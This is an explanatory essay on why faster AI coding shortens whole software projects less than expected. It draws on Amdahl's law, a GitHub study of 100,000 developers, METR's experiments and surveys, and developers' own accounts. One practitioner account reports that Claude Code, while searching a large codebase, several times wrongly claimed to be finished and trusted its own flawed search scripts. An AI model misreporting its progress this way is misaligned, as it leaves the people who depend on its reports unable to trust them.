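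At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing about 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, but AI-written changes still spent longer in human review. Late in the study, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review, which shortened the human-review time for many pull requests.

Practitioners disagree about whether it is safe to rely on AI code review. Among the sources that Agarwal and colleagues quote, one reports that an AI reviewer caught about 82% of deliberately planted bugs, with 15% false alarms. Another complains that automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only when a system is busy. An AI reviewer also can't tell that a tax rule is wrong for the building firm if nobody has recorded where the firm takes its deliveries.

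In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, requiring human approval for every change adds delay, which a company can reduce by requiring approval only for risky changes. The hypothetical company could let AI approve a new column in a sales report and ask Ben to approve anything that affects tax. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey most often named self-review before submission as one of their two most helpful measures (27%), followed by telling reviewers what the change was meant to achieve (26%). These are opinions, and the researchers didn't measure the effect on review times.

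### Releasing services in order

Teams often can't release approved changes to several services at the same time. Suppose the accounts service sends a field called "sales area", which the other 11 services read, and the customer region is meant to replace it. If the accounts team swapped the fields, every service that still expected the sales area could fail.

Releasing all 12 services at the same time wouldn't reliably solve this. A large service usually has many copies running on different machines, and replacing them takes time, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. A staged release, which starts with a small share of users, deliberately makes that period longer.

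The company therefore releases the change in three steps. First, the accounts service sends both the sales area and the region. Then each of the other services switches to the region when its team is ready. Finally, the accounts service stops sending the sales area. This last step has to wait for some time after the last switch, because the payment team may find a fault and return to its previous version, which needs the sales area.

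An agent can write all three steps on the first day, including the code that handles both fields, which used to be tedious extra work. But the last step can't be released until all 11 services have switched.

Benchmarks such as *CrossSWE* don't test whether an agent can split a change into steps that are safe to release. For its login-cookie fix, a team would first make the receiving program accept both the old and new cookie formats, then change the program that supplies the cookies. An agent can pass the benchmark without producing the version that accepts both formats.

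### The waits that remain

Suppose agents write all the code for the customer region on the first day of implementation. The 21 days of review, waiting and release could then look like this:

| Step | Days of review | Days of waiting and release | What the project waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts service sends both fields | 2 | 2 | Staged release |
| Company fills in the region on old records | 0 | 1 | The new field, which must already be in use |
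| Other 11 services switch to the region | 6 | 6 | Three days of month-end closing at the payment team, then three of staged release |
| Accounts service drops the old field | 1 | 3 | Two days of checking that nothing reads it, then release |
| Total | 9 | 12 | |

Because the code is ready early, reviewers could read the changes to the other 11 services during the three days when the company releases the accounts service and fills in the old records. That would cut the 21 days to 18. If AI did every review within minutes, 12 days would remain. The payment team could shorten its staged release by accepting more risk, but it would still have to wait three days for the accountants to close the books.

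## How much faster coding shortens a whole project

Even if coding agents wrote the customer region instantly, the hypothetical company would still need 36 days for everything else. A formula from computer engineering gives the length of the project for any coding speed. It requires the share of project time spent on coding, which is hard to find for real projects.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run on several processors at once. The rest takes as long as before, so it limits how fast the whole program can become. The resulting formula, Amdahl's law, applies to any process whose steps follow one another.

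Let T be the original time, p the share of it that goes to the step a tool speeds up, and s the speedup of that step. The step used to take pT and now takes pT/s. Everything else still takes (1 − p)T. The speedup of the whole is the old time divided by the new time, and T cancels out:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the customer region project, implementation takes 24 of the 60 days, so p = 0.4. If agents make coding five times faster, the speedup for the whole project is 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or 1.47. Implementation falls from 24 days to 4.8, and the project from 60 days to 40.8.

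As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), the same limit as in Brooks's argument about accidental work. With instant coding, the project would therefore take 36 days, a speedup of 1.67. A tool that makes coding five times faster already saves 19.2 days, so instant coding would save only 4.8 more.

Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, report in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* that, in their experience, even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brings only modest gains in how quickly, or how much, software gets delivered. In the example, if coding were ten times faster, the project would take 38.4 days, a speedup of 1.56 times.

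### When other steps change too

A tool that speeds up coding may slow down something else. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives a version of the law in which every step has its own speedup:

speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Each w is a step's share of the original time, and an s below 1 means the step got slower. Suppose agents make coding five times faster but reviewers need twice as long. Coding then takes 0.4/5, or 0.08, of the original time. Review took 9 of the 60 days, so its share rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.5, or 0.30. The other steps still take 0.45. The total is 0.83, so the speedup is 1/0.83, or about 1.20, and the project takes 49.8 days.

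Doubling the review time is a pessimistic assumption. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review. An increase of that size would give a total of 42.6 days and a speedup of 1.41.

The example also has the company build its 12 services one after another, which makes the tool's effect look larger. If each of the four teams owns three services and all four work at the same time, implementation takes 6 days and the whole project takes 42. Coding is then only a seventh of the elapsed time, so a faster tool can save much less time.

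| Change | Days before | Days after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding five times faster | 60 | 40.8 | 1.47 |
| Instant coding | 60 | 36 | 1.67 |
| Coding five times faster, review twice as long | 60 | 49.8 | 1.20 |
| Teams already work in parallel, coding five times faster | 42 | 37.2 | 1.13 |
| Teams already work in parallel, coding five times faster, review twice as long | 42 | 46.2 | 0.91 |

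In the last row the project gets slower, even though coding is five times faster. The parallel teams had only 6 days of coding to shorten, so they saved less time than the 9 days added to review. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on AI-assisted development, finds a similar pattern in earlier studies of coding assistants. Gains tend to appear where checking takes little effort, and losses where it takes a lot.

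The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that steps keep their order and never overlap. With instant coding, reviewers can start early and save another three days, so the project takes 33 days. That is a speedup of 1.82, above the formula's ceiling of 1.67.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, applies the law with similar caution. In its example, a tool that works 20 times faster on a fifth of the job makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. But real workflows aren't serial, and agents may also help with specification, debugging and verification, which would make the share they speed up larger than a fifth. Large gains from AI are therefore compatible with the law, though a project's speedup can't be read directly from the speedup in coding.

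### How much of developers' time goes to coding

The 40% in the example is invented. Real developers are often said to code for about an hour a day. In December 2024, while announcing new features for its own AI assistant, Amazon Web Services wrote that developers report spending "just one hour per day" on actual coding, according to Fortune (2024).

The *Global Code Time Report*, from Software.com, gives a more exact figure of 52 minutes of coding per working day, based on data from over 250,000 developers. This includes only time spent writing or editing code in an editor, so half an hour of reading a difficult file without typing is not counted.

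In June and July 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five working days (*Time Warp*, 2025). Coding new features took about 11% of the week, slightly less than communication and meetings at 12%. The developers reported debugging (9%), refactoring and writing tests separately. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push that may have changed how developers spent their time.

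Broader definitions of coding give much higher figures. In a June 2019 survey described in Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, developers spent 32% of the week writing or improving code, 19% on maintenance and 12% on testing. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several such studies and finds shares of 11–16% in surveys with detailed lists of activities, but above 60% in one study because it included work such as debugging and refactoring.

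| Source | What counts as coding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Code Time Report* | Actively writing or editing in a code editor | 52 minutes a day, or 11% of a 40-hour week |
| AWS, in Fortune | "Actual coding", as developers report it | One hour a day, or 12.5% of eight hours |
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding new features | 11% |
| Sonar | Writing or improving code | 32% |
| Sonar, with two more categories | The same, plus maintenance and testing | 63% |
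| Study cited in *Knowledge Activation* | Coding, debugging, refactoring and similar work | Over 60% |

So most of the disagreement is about definitions. Coding agents also debug, run tests and refactor, so the broad figures are a better measure of the work they can speed up than the hour a day is. The surveys also depend on memory. According to *Developers spend most of their time not coding*, the research firm IDC asked people to divide "the typical month" by percentage. The surveys by IDC, Sonar, and Kumar and colleagues all predate coding agents.

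### Why a share of effort is not a share of elapsed time

Time-use studies measure the share of effort spent on coding, but p is the share of elapsed time during which coding holds the project up. The share of effort can be higher or lower than p, so even a perfect time-use study would not measure p.

A developer who spends most of the day in meetings and codes for one hour needs ten working days to finish a change that requires ten hours of coding. A tool that makes coding five times faster cuts this to two hours of coding, which takes two days, so the speedup is 5. Amdahl's law with p = 1/8, coding's share of the working day, predicts a speedup of only 1.11. This prediction is too low because only coding was holding the change up.

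A developer spends two full days coding a change, then waits eight days for another team while working on something else. Coding is nearly all the effort in the change but only a fifth of the elapsed time. A tool that makes coding five times faster shortens the ten days to 8.4, a speedup of 1.19 times.

Surveys of elapsed time tend not to separate the steps. In one that VentureBeat reported in about 2022, code took nearly a week to get from concept to production, but that figure doesn't show how much of the week anyone spent coding. A company therefore has to work out p, the share of project time spent coding, from its own records. The speedup depends heavily on p. If coding becomes five times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1.19 when p is 0.2 and 1.92 when p is 0.6.

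### What happened to 100,000 developers' output

In a study dated May 2026, Demirer and colleagues used an approach that doesn't require p, measuring how much output rose at each stage of software production after developers adopted AI tools.

The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data on GitHub Copilot. Other tools leave public traces. For example, the researchers dated a developer's adoption of Claude Code from the developer's first commit of CLAUDE.md, a settings file the tool reads.

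People often start using a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a before-and-after comparison would count work they were going to do anyway as an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools. This developer had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. For tools with less exact adoption dates, they matched by week and required both developers to have been active that week. Going back a year matters because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

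The researchers divided each person's weekly output by their average before the adoption date, then subtracted the match's result from the adopter's. Economists call this a matched event study. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

The table shows the percentage increase at each stage. The last column shows the same estimate for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

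| Stage | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working unattended | All three added | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 | 183 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 | 68 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 | 23 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 | 22 |
| Repositories worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 | 4 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not measured | 30 | 12 |

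The paper's main result is that AI tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Both figures are sums of estimates from different groups of people. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so the study didn't follow anyone from no AI to all three tools. The release figure also leaves out unattended agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Excluding them from the commit figure too lowers it to about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

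For agents working beside the developer, the release figure ranged from about zero among Codex users to 38% among people who had also adopted GitHub's unattended agent.

### The placebo tests

The matching might not remove all the effects of being busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription with extra collaboration features) and Docker. Both produced a spike in commits that mostly faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, the effect of GitHub Pro was too small to distinguish from zero, and Docker's had settled at 23%. Even if all of Docker's effect came from busy people adopting tools, agents working beside the developer would still have raised commits by 86%.

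The test is less reassuring for releases. Docker raised them by 12%, which is more than autocomplete did and over half the increase from agents working beside the developer. Subtracting Docker's effect would leave a gain of 8% for those agents, with a wide margin of error. This subtraction probably removes too much, because packaging a program well makes it easier to release. Still, AI's effect on releases could be well below 30%.

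### More apps, no more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether more software was reaching the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On the Google Play Store, new apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

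To measure total use of new apps, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They found no rise in the three larger stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

App usage may have stayed flat because the additional apps are worse, or because people don't have time to discover and try twice as many. The second explanation has nothing to do with how software is made, so flat usage is weak evidence of a bottleneck in production. But it shows that counting new apps overstates how much AI has benefited users so far.

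### How far extra code can replace human effort

To describe how gains shrink from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining two inputs. One is the output of the stage before, x, such as finished code. The other is the effort that goes into the current stage, e, such as reviewing that code. The stage's output is

y = (αx^r + (1 − α)e^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight α determines how much the first input matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as with bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

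Their estimate is σ = 0.25, which makes r = −3. For a simple illustration, give both inputs equal weight and start with one unit of each, so that output is also 1. If AI doubles the supply of code while human effort stays the same, output becomes

(0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so adding code can raise output by at most 26%.

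Amdahl's law is a special case of this formula. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, then r = −1, and with equal weights the output is 1/(0.5/x + 0.5), which is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. Doubling the code would then raise output by 33%, and unlimited code would double it. An elasticity of 0.25 therefore implies a tighter limit than Amdahl's law.

The calculation also assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. A developer who saves five hours of coding and spends them reviewing colleagues' changes would raise output further, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust in this way. Companies can also shift effort to the later stages deliberately. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

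The 0.25 comes from the autocomplete column alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The researchers started from its 228% rise in lines, applied the formula five times to get from lines to releases, and chose the values that best reproduced the gains in between. These were σ = 0.25 and a 1% rise in one stage's output raising the next stage's by about 0.75%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents working beside the developer raised releases by 20%, and their gains in files, commits and pull requests also exceeded the model's predictions. This fits the researchers' view that agents help directly with later stages too.

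However, Docker, which writes no code, fits the model about as well as autocomplete does. From Docker's 183% rise in lines, the same formula and fitted values predict increases of 52% in files (68% measured), 29% in commits (23% measured), 19% in pull requests (22% measured), 13% in repositories (4% measured) and 9% in releases (12% measured).

One possible reason is that any burst of coding, with or without AI, leads to a much smaller increase in releases, which would support the model. Another is that people who have just started a project write a lot of code and adopt new tools at the same time, so the pattern would reflect when people adopt tools. The data can't separate these explanations. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive, and 0.25 is best treated as a rough description of how different kinds of GitHub activity rise and fall together, not as a measured limit on what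 AI can do.

### Whether human work explains the gap

Even if the elasticity is wrong, it could still be true that human work in the later stages keeps most of the extra code from becoming finished software. But part of the gap between commits and releases may come from how the researchers counted them.

Commits vary in size, so if agents save their progress more often than people do, the number of commits can rise without any more work getting done. Demirer and colleagues checked for this and found that the average number of lines per commit didn't fall. This evidence is only partly convincing, because agents also tend to write more lines for the same job.

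The release count has larger problems. For each week, the researchers counted how many of the repositories a developer had worked on in the previous 12 weeks published at least one release. A one-line fix and six months of work both count as one release. If a project has 20 contributors and one of them starts using an agent, that person's commits may double while the project's releases hardly change, even if nothing is delaying the code.

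The estimate for releases also leaves out anyone whose projects had no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined. This removed nearly nine in ten of the agent adoptions in the commit estimate. It also excluded people publishing software for the first time, who may be behind much of the growth in the App Store. All of this may make the effect on releases look smaller than it was.

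However, the 180% probably overstates how much more code a full-time developer produces, because it is an average of individual percentages. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. With agents working beside them, the most active tenth of developers made just 12% more commits. Among those whose projects released most often, releases didn't rise at all. The gap is much narrower for these people, mainly because they produced less extra code to begin with.

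Teams may also use the time they save to build more instead of finishing sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law in 1988, pointing out that people with a faster computer often give it a bigger problem. The hypothetical company could keep its 60-day schedule and use the 24 days of implementation to write five times as much code. At the old speed, this larger project would have taken 156 days, so by this measure the speedup is 2.6 instead of 1.47. But this assumes that five times as much code needs no extra design or review, which is rarely true.

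In a survey described in Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, developers reported spending the time they saved on improving code, building new features and writing documentation. Customers could receive much more even if the number of releases rises only slightly. For example, an online shop that releases an update every second Thursday publishes the same number of updates whether each has two new features or ten.

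This seriously weakens the release figures as evidence that bottlenecks limit total output, but it gives much less support to the claim that projects finish sooner. A company that spends its saved days on extra features doesn't deliver the customer region any earlier. Amdahl's law also doesn't depend on the GitHub data. Even if the true effect on releases were twice as large, coding five times faster wouldn't make a project five times shorter when most of its time goes to other things.

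The study is also somewhat dated, since its estimates end in early February 2026, before most of the year's new models came out. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The gains in coding are therefore probably larger now, but it is unknown whether software releases have kept pace.

Finally, the study leaves out companies' internal software. In November 2025, only about 24% of the people using GitHub's unattended agent used it in public repositories at all. The researchers could see about 73% of that group's use of the agent, so the study probably describes that group fairly well, but not the other three quarters of users.

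Bottlenecks are probably no weaker inside companies than in open-source projects. Someone who runs a small open-source project alone can publish a release at any time, while Ana needs Ben's approval and a place in the payment team's schedule. More direct evidence comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the time from first commit to merge grew even as each engineer merged twice as many pull requests.

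## What practitioners report and how reliable it is

Records of commits and releases don't show how developers spend the rest of their week. Developers can fill that gap by reporting, for example, that they spent a day waiting for another team. Many also estimate how much faster AI has made them, but those estimates are much less reliable.

### Estimates from March 2025

In March 2025, shortly after Claude Code came out, a LessWrong user asked why there was no sign of five or ten times as much software when many programmers said AI had made them five or ten times as productive. The people who replied mostly used chatbots or Cursor, and a few were early users of Claude Code.

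Many practitioners described a large gain on a few tasks and a small one overall. One programmer reported being ten times faster at one kind of task and about 5% more productive in total. Those figures are consistent under Amdahl's law if the task used to take about 5% of the programmer's time. Another estimated the overall gain at about 10%, because much of the job was working out with a product manager or clients what to build. Other overall estimates were 10–30% and 20–50%.

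The gains on single tasks depended heavily on how fast the programmer would have been without AI. One programmer made a few small changes five to ten times faster with AI, but the changes were in SQL and HTML, which they didn't know well, so they would have been unusually slow without it.

Some people did report a doubling or more. One reported being about 1.2 times as fast with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.5 times with the next version, and "solidly over 2x" with Claude Code. Another said they would be five to ten times faster than two years earlier if handed a list of things to make, but couldn't give an overall figure because coding was only part of the job.

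One reply used a small example to show why faster programming may not increase a company's output. A business analyst, a programmer and a tester each spend a day on every task, so the company finishes one task a day. If the programmer becomes twice as fast, the company still finishes one task a day, because the analyst and the tester can't handle more. Each task is finished half a day sooner, though, so a customer waiting for it gains a little.

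Other participants doubted the large figures. People who gain nothing from a tool seldom post about it. One contributor knew somebody who swore he was many times as productive, while his colleagues were quietly trying to keep him out of their work because of the problems he caused. A developer easily notices finishing a task in an hour, but doesn't count the afternoon a colleague later spends repairing it.

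### Accounts from 2026

A year later, developers reported that their work had changed. One front-end developer wrote that the share of their code written with AI had risen from about 50% to about 90% in a year. The developer goes to meetings to settle the requirements, then breaks them into tasks for Cursor, often with three or four prompts of a couple of paragraphs each. The developer then reviews the code, makes minor edits, tests it and releases it. By the developer's account, testing almost never finds an error that the AI introduced. Most of the edits remove surplus code, because the AI tends to copy a block into two new places when it should have moved it.

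The developer did not estimate a speedup, but the account shows what work remained when coding took up so little of the job. The developer also called the work fairly simple.

In the same discussion, another developer described racing Claude Code to find places in more than a million lines of code where information from one user's request could leak into the next. The developer used nothing more advanced than Copilot and finished in about four hours. Claude Code was still working after seven and had wrongly reported several times that it was done. It wrote its own search scripts and relied on their results, even when they missed the example in the developer's instructions. Newer models may well do better, but the developer had chosen this task expecting Claude Code to win.

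This developer also explained why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. AI wrote about 75% of the code the developer merged. Most of that was tests or boilerplate, routine code that every program of a certain kind needs. Of the remaining code that reached users, AI wrote only about 20%.

Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* includes two accounts from the same engineer, months apart. In January 2026 the senior engineer in Silicon Valley, who had recently switched to Claude Code, guessed that a task that used to take a week now took two days. Months later the engineer wrote that features built with Claude Code had crashed the company's product twice, and that their boss had threatened to fire them if it happened again. The engineer went back to writing most code by hand. The January guess may have been right about the time needed to write a feature, but it was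 made before the crashes and couldn't account for them.

Newport concludes that handing all coding to AI isn't currently sustainable. Some of the readers who replied agree. A developer of complicated reinsurance software had to redo most of the tickets they had used Claude Code for. But another reader had built various new products with it since the start of the year, using Codex to review Claude's work, and reported that all were running well and a few were earning money. The difference probably has a lot to do with the code, since a new product has no existing rules for an agent to break.

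A former engineering manager who had returned to programming described a less obvious drawback. Claude Fable fixed a nasty bug immediately. The engineer spent several days reviewing the fix before showing it to colleagues, who approved it quickly. A week later, the engineer could barely explain the fix to their manager.

Detailed accounts of projects across many services, like the one in *Am I the baddie?*, are rare.

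### What "three times faster" can mean

In January, the senior engineer guessed how much time AI saved on a task. Other people who say AI has sped them up mean that they produce more, that they do work they would otherwise have skipped, or that a project finished earlier.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate productivity from output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful for code that agents write. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

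Accounts of personal projects often describe work that nobody would otherwise have done. In February 2026, jmmv (2026) used Claude Code to revive a blogging service that had long been untouched, starting with a feature for deleting comments. Willison (2026) describes a larger case. Lalit Maganti had wanted better tools for the database SQLite for eight years, but kept putting the project off because it meant working through more than 400 grammar rules. With AI, Maganti built the tools in three months. The speedup is unknown, because Maganti wasn't building the tools during those eight years and nobody knows how long they would have taken by hand.

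METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how much such figures can differ for one person on one day. Suppose a developer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The developer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now produces 4 of each.

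METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Under this formula a developer needs both, and each additional unit of only one adds less value. The old day was worth √(4 × 0.8), or 1.79, and the new one is worth √(4 × 4), or 4.

| Question | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the developer now do the old day's work? | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
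| How much more is the new day's work worth? | 4 / 1.79 | 2.24 |
| How much longer would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 |

The figure of 1.67 again follows from Amdahl's law, since half the developer's time went to work that became five times faster. The figure of 3 is the highest because it counts every extra pull request as five hours of work, the time each took before AI, although the developer wrote so many only because they had become quicker to write. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quicker.

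The three figures always come in this order if people know which tasks AI speeds up and divide their time sensibly, which they don't always do. The formula for value is also just an example.

The lowest figure is the most relevant to somebody waiting for the customer region, and even that may be too high because it leaves out the wait for Ben.

### METR's experiments

METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, is the main reason to distrust people's own estimates. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

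This result is out of date as a measurement of AI tools, and it had limits even at the time. The developers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and critics pointed out that many of them were using Cursor's agent for the first time. Even with newer models, there may well still be a gap between what developers experience and what they believe.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

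METR thinks the real speedup was larger, because the experiment missed the cases where AI helps most. Developers who rely on AI increasingly refused to join, since they would have to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

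For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to four and a half hours each and the other two to one hour each. The total time for all ten falls from 50 hours to 38, or by 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks with the largest savings out of the experiment, the measured time falls from 40 hours to 36, or by only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much the missing cases could change the result. The experiment's overall speedup was 6%, and the reanalysis found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. To test how much selection might hide, the author chose values that favoured AI and got a speedup of about 20%. The true speedup could be higher, because a few tasks that go from 20 hours to two can outweigh dozens that hardly change.

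Time was also hard to measure in the second experiment, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. Developers did the experiment's tasks one at a time, so it couldn't measure what someone gains by running several agents at once.

### Surveys and transcripts

Since experiments without AI have become harder to run, METR has tried easier methods. In one, described by METR (2026) in February, it used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for whatever was successfully produced in 5,305 Claude Code sessions, based on their transcripts. The sessions were run by seven METR staff in January 2026. METR divided the estimate by the time the staff actually spent and got time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the largest savings kept more than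 two main agents running on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. When METR compared the model's time estimates with 34 human estimates, the model's were usually longer. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, that person wouldn't have done about three and a half without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates for engineers using Codex, because without AI they would have built less or built it differently.

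METR probably also underestimated the time the staff spent, because it counted only ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message to the agent. Somebody who read the agent's code for half an hour without typing would add nothing to the count.

The savings also apply only to work done with Claude Code. Most of the staff didn't code with it all day, so their overall gain was probably smaller.

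Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't, which suggests that people were guessing.

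METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first experiment. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

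The 40-percentage-point gap between perceived and actual gains comes from 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that measured both for the same people. It would therefore be wrong to correct every estimate by subtracting that amount. In the transcript study, the staff members' own estimates were lower than the model's.

Satisfaction is an even poorer guide to speed. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but, by their own estimate, saved at most half an hour. The highest available answer was "2+ hours", so a developer who saved two full days would have given the same answer as one who saved two hours.

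The research literature also leans towards positive results. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies published since 2023. Among results about productivity itself, 71% of those based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 54.5% of those based on objective measures. Part of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean either that their productivity stayed the same or that it fell.

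Wittig and colleagues counted only whether each result was positive or negative. They couldn't calculate an average speedup because the studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Still, only 10% of the results were negative, so a slowdown like the one in METR's first experiment was unusual even among studies of older tools.

The table converts METR's main results into speedups, where a figure below 1 means that AI made the work slower.

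| Evidence | Period | Speedup | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first experiment | February–June 2025 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | Many participants new to Cursor's agent |
| METR, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) | Too low |
| METR, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) | Too low |
| METR, transcripts | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 | Too high |
| METR, survey, value of work | February–April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high |
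| METR, survey, speed of tasks | February–April 2026 | 3 | Too high as a measure of value |

For early 2026, the overall gain for a typical heavy user seems most likely to fall between the results of the second experiment and the survey, perhaps 1.2 to 2 times. This range is a judgment rather than a calculation, and later models have probably raised the gain. All of these figures cover individuals and their tasks, and none measures how much sooner a project involving several teams was finished.

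### What people know about their delays

Developers have to imagine doing the same work without AI to estimate a speedup, but they can remember or look up that an approval took six days. They may still misjudge how many hours they spend in meetings, but they are unlikely to make up that a project was waiting for another team.

The clearest account of such delays is *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience who uses Copilot's agents and Claude Code at home and at work. The post tries to explain why agents seem so incredible in personal use but change so little at most large companies. To the programmer, the claim that the same engineers can now do ten times as much seems partly true for very small teams, but less true as an organisation grows and has more dependencies.

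The post compares software development to two people carrying something heavy down stairs. Either could go faster alone, but they have to stay in step. Every new feature also makes work for people who didn't build it, such as support staff who have to learn how it behaves. A programmer's day now involves switching between perhaps five tasks and reading pages of an agent's analysis to find the relevant part.

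Other developers describe specific limits. The developer of the learning platform iximiuz Labs mostly runs one agent at a time. According to iximiuz, agents are far less useful if they can't test their changes in a working copy of the whole system, two agents sharing one copy get in each other's way, and a second copy would take too much time and money. ezyang (2026) points out that people would be surprised if a coding agent asked about partner teams or the organisation's priorities for the next six months, so somebody else has to consider these.

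Accounts of what AI can't do go out of date faster than accounts of what people are waiting for. In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the developer David Abram, who had always found understanding systems, debugging and design harder than typing code. Abram thought language models could solve none of these problems, but agents now do a good deal of debugging. His last point, that people still have to choose what should exist, has held up better. Anthropic also found in its data on Claude Code that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

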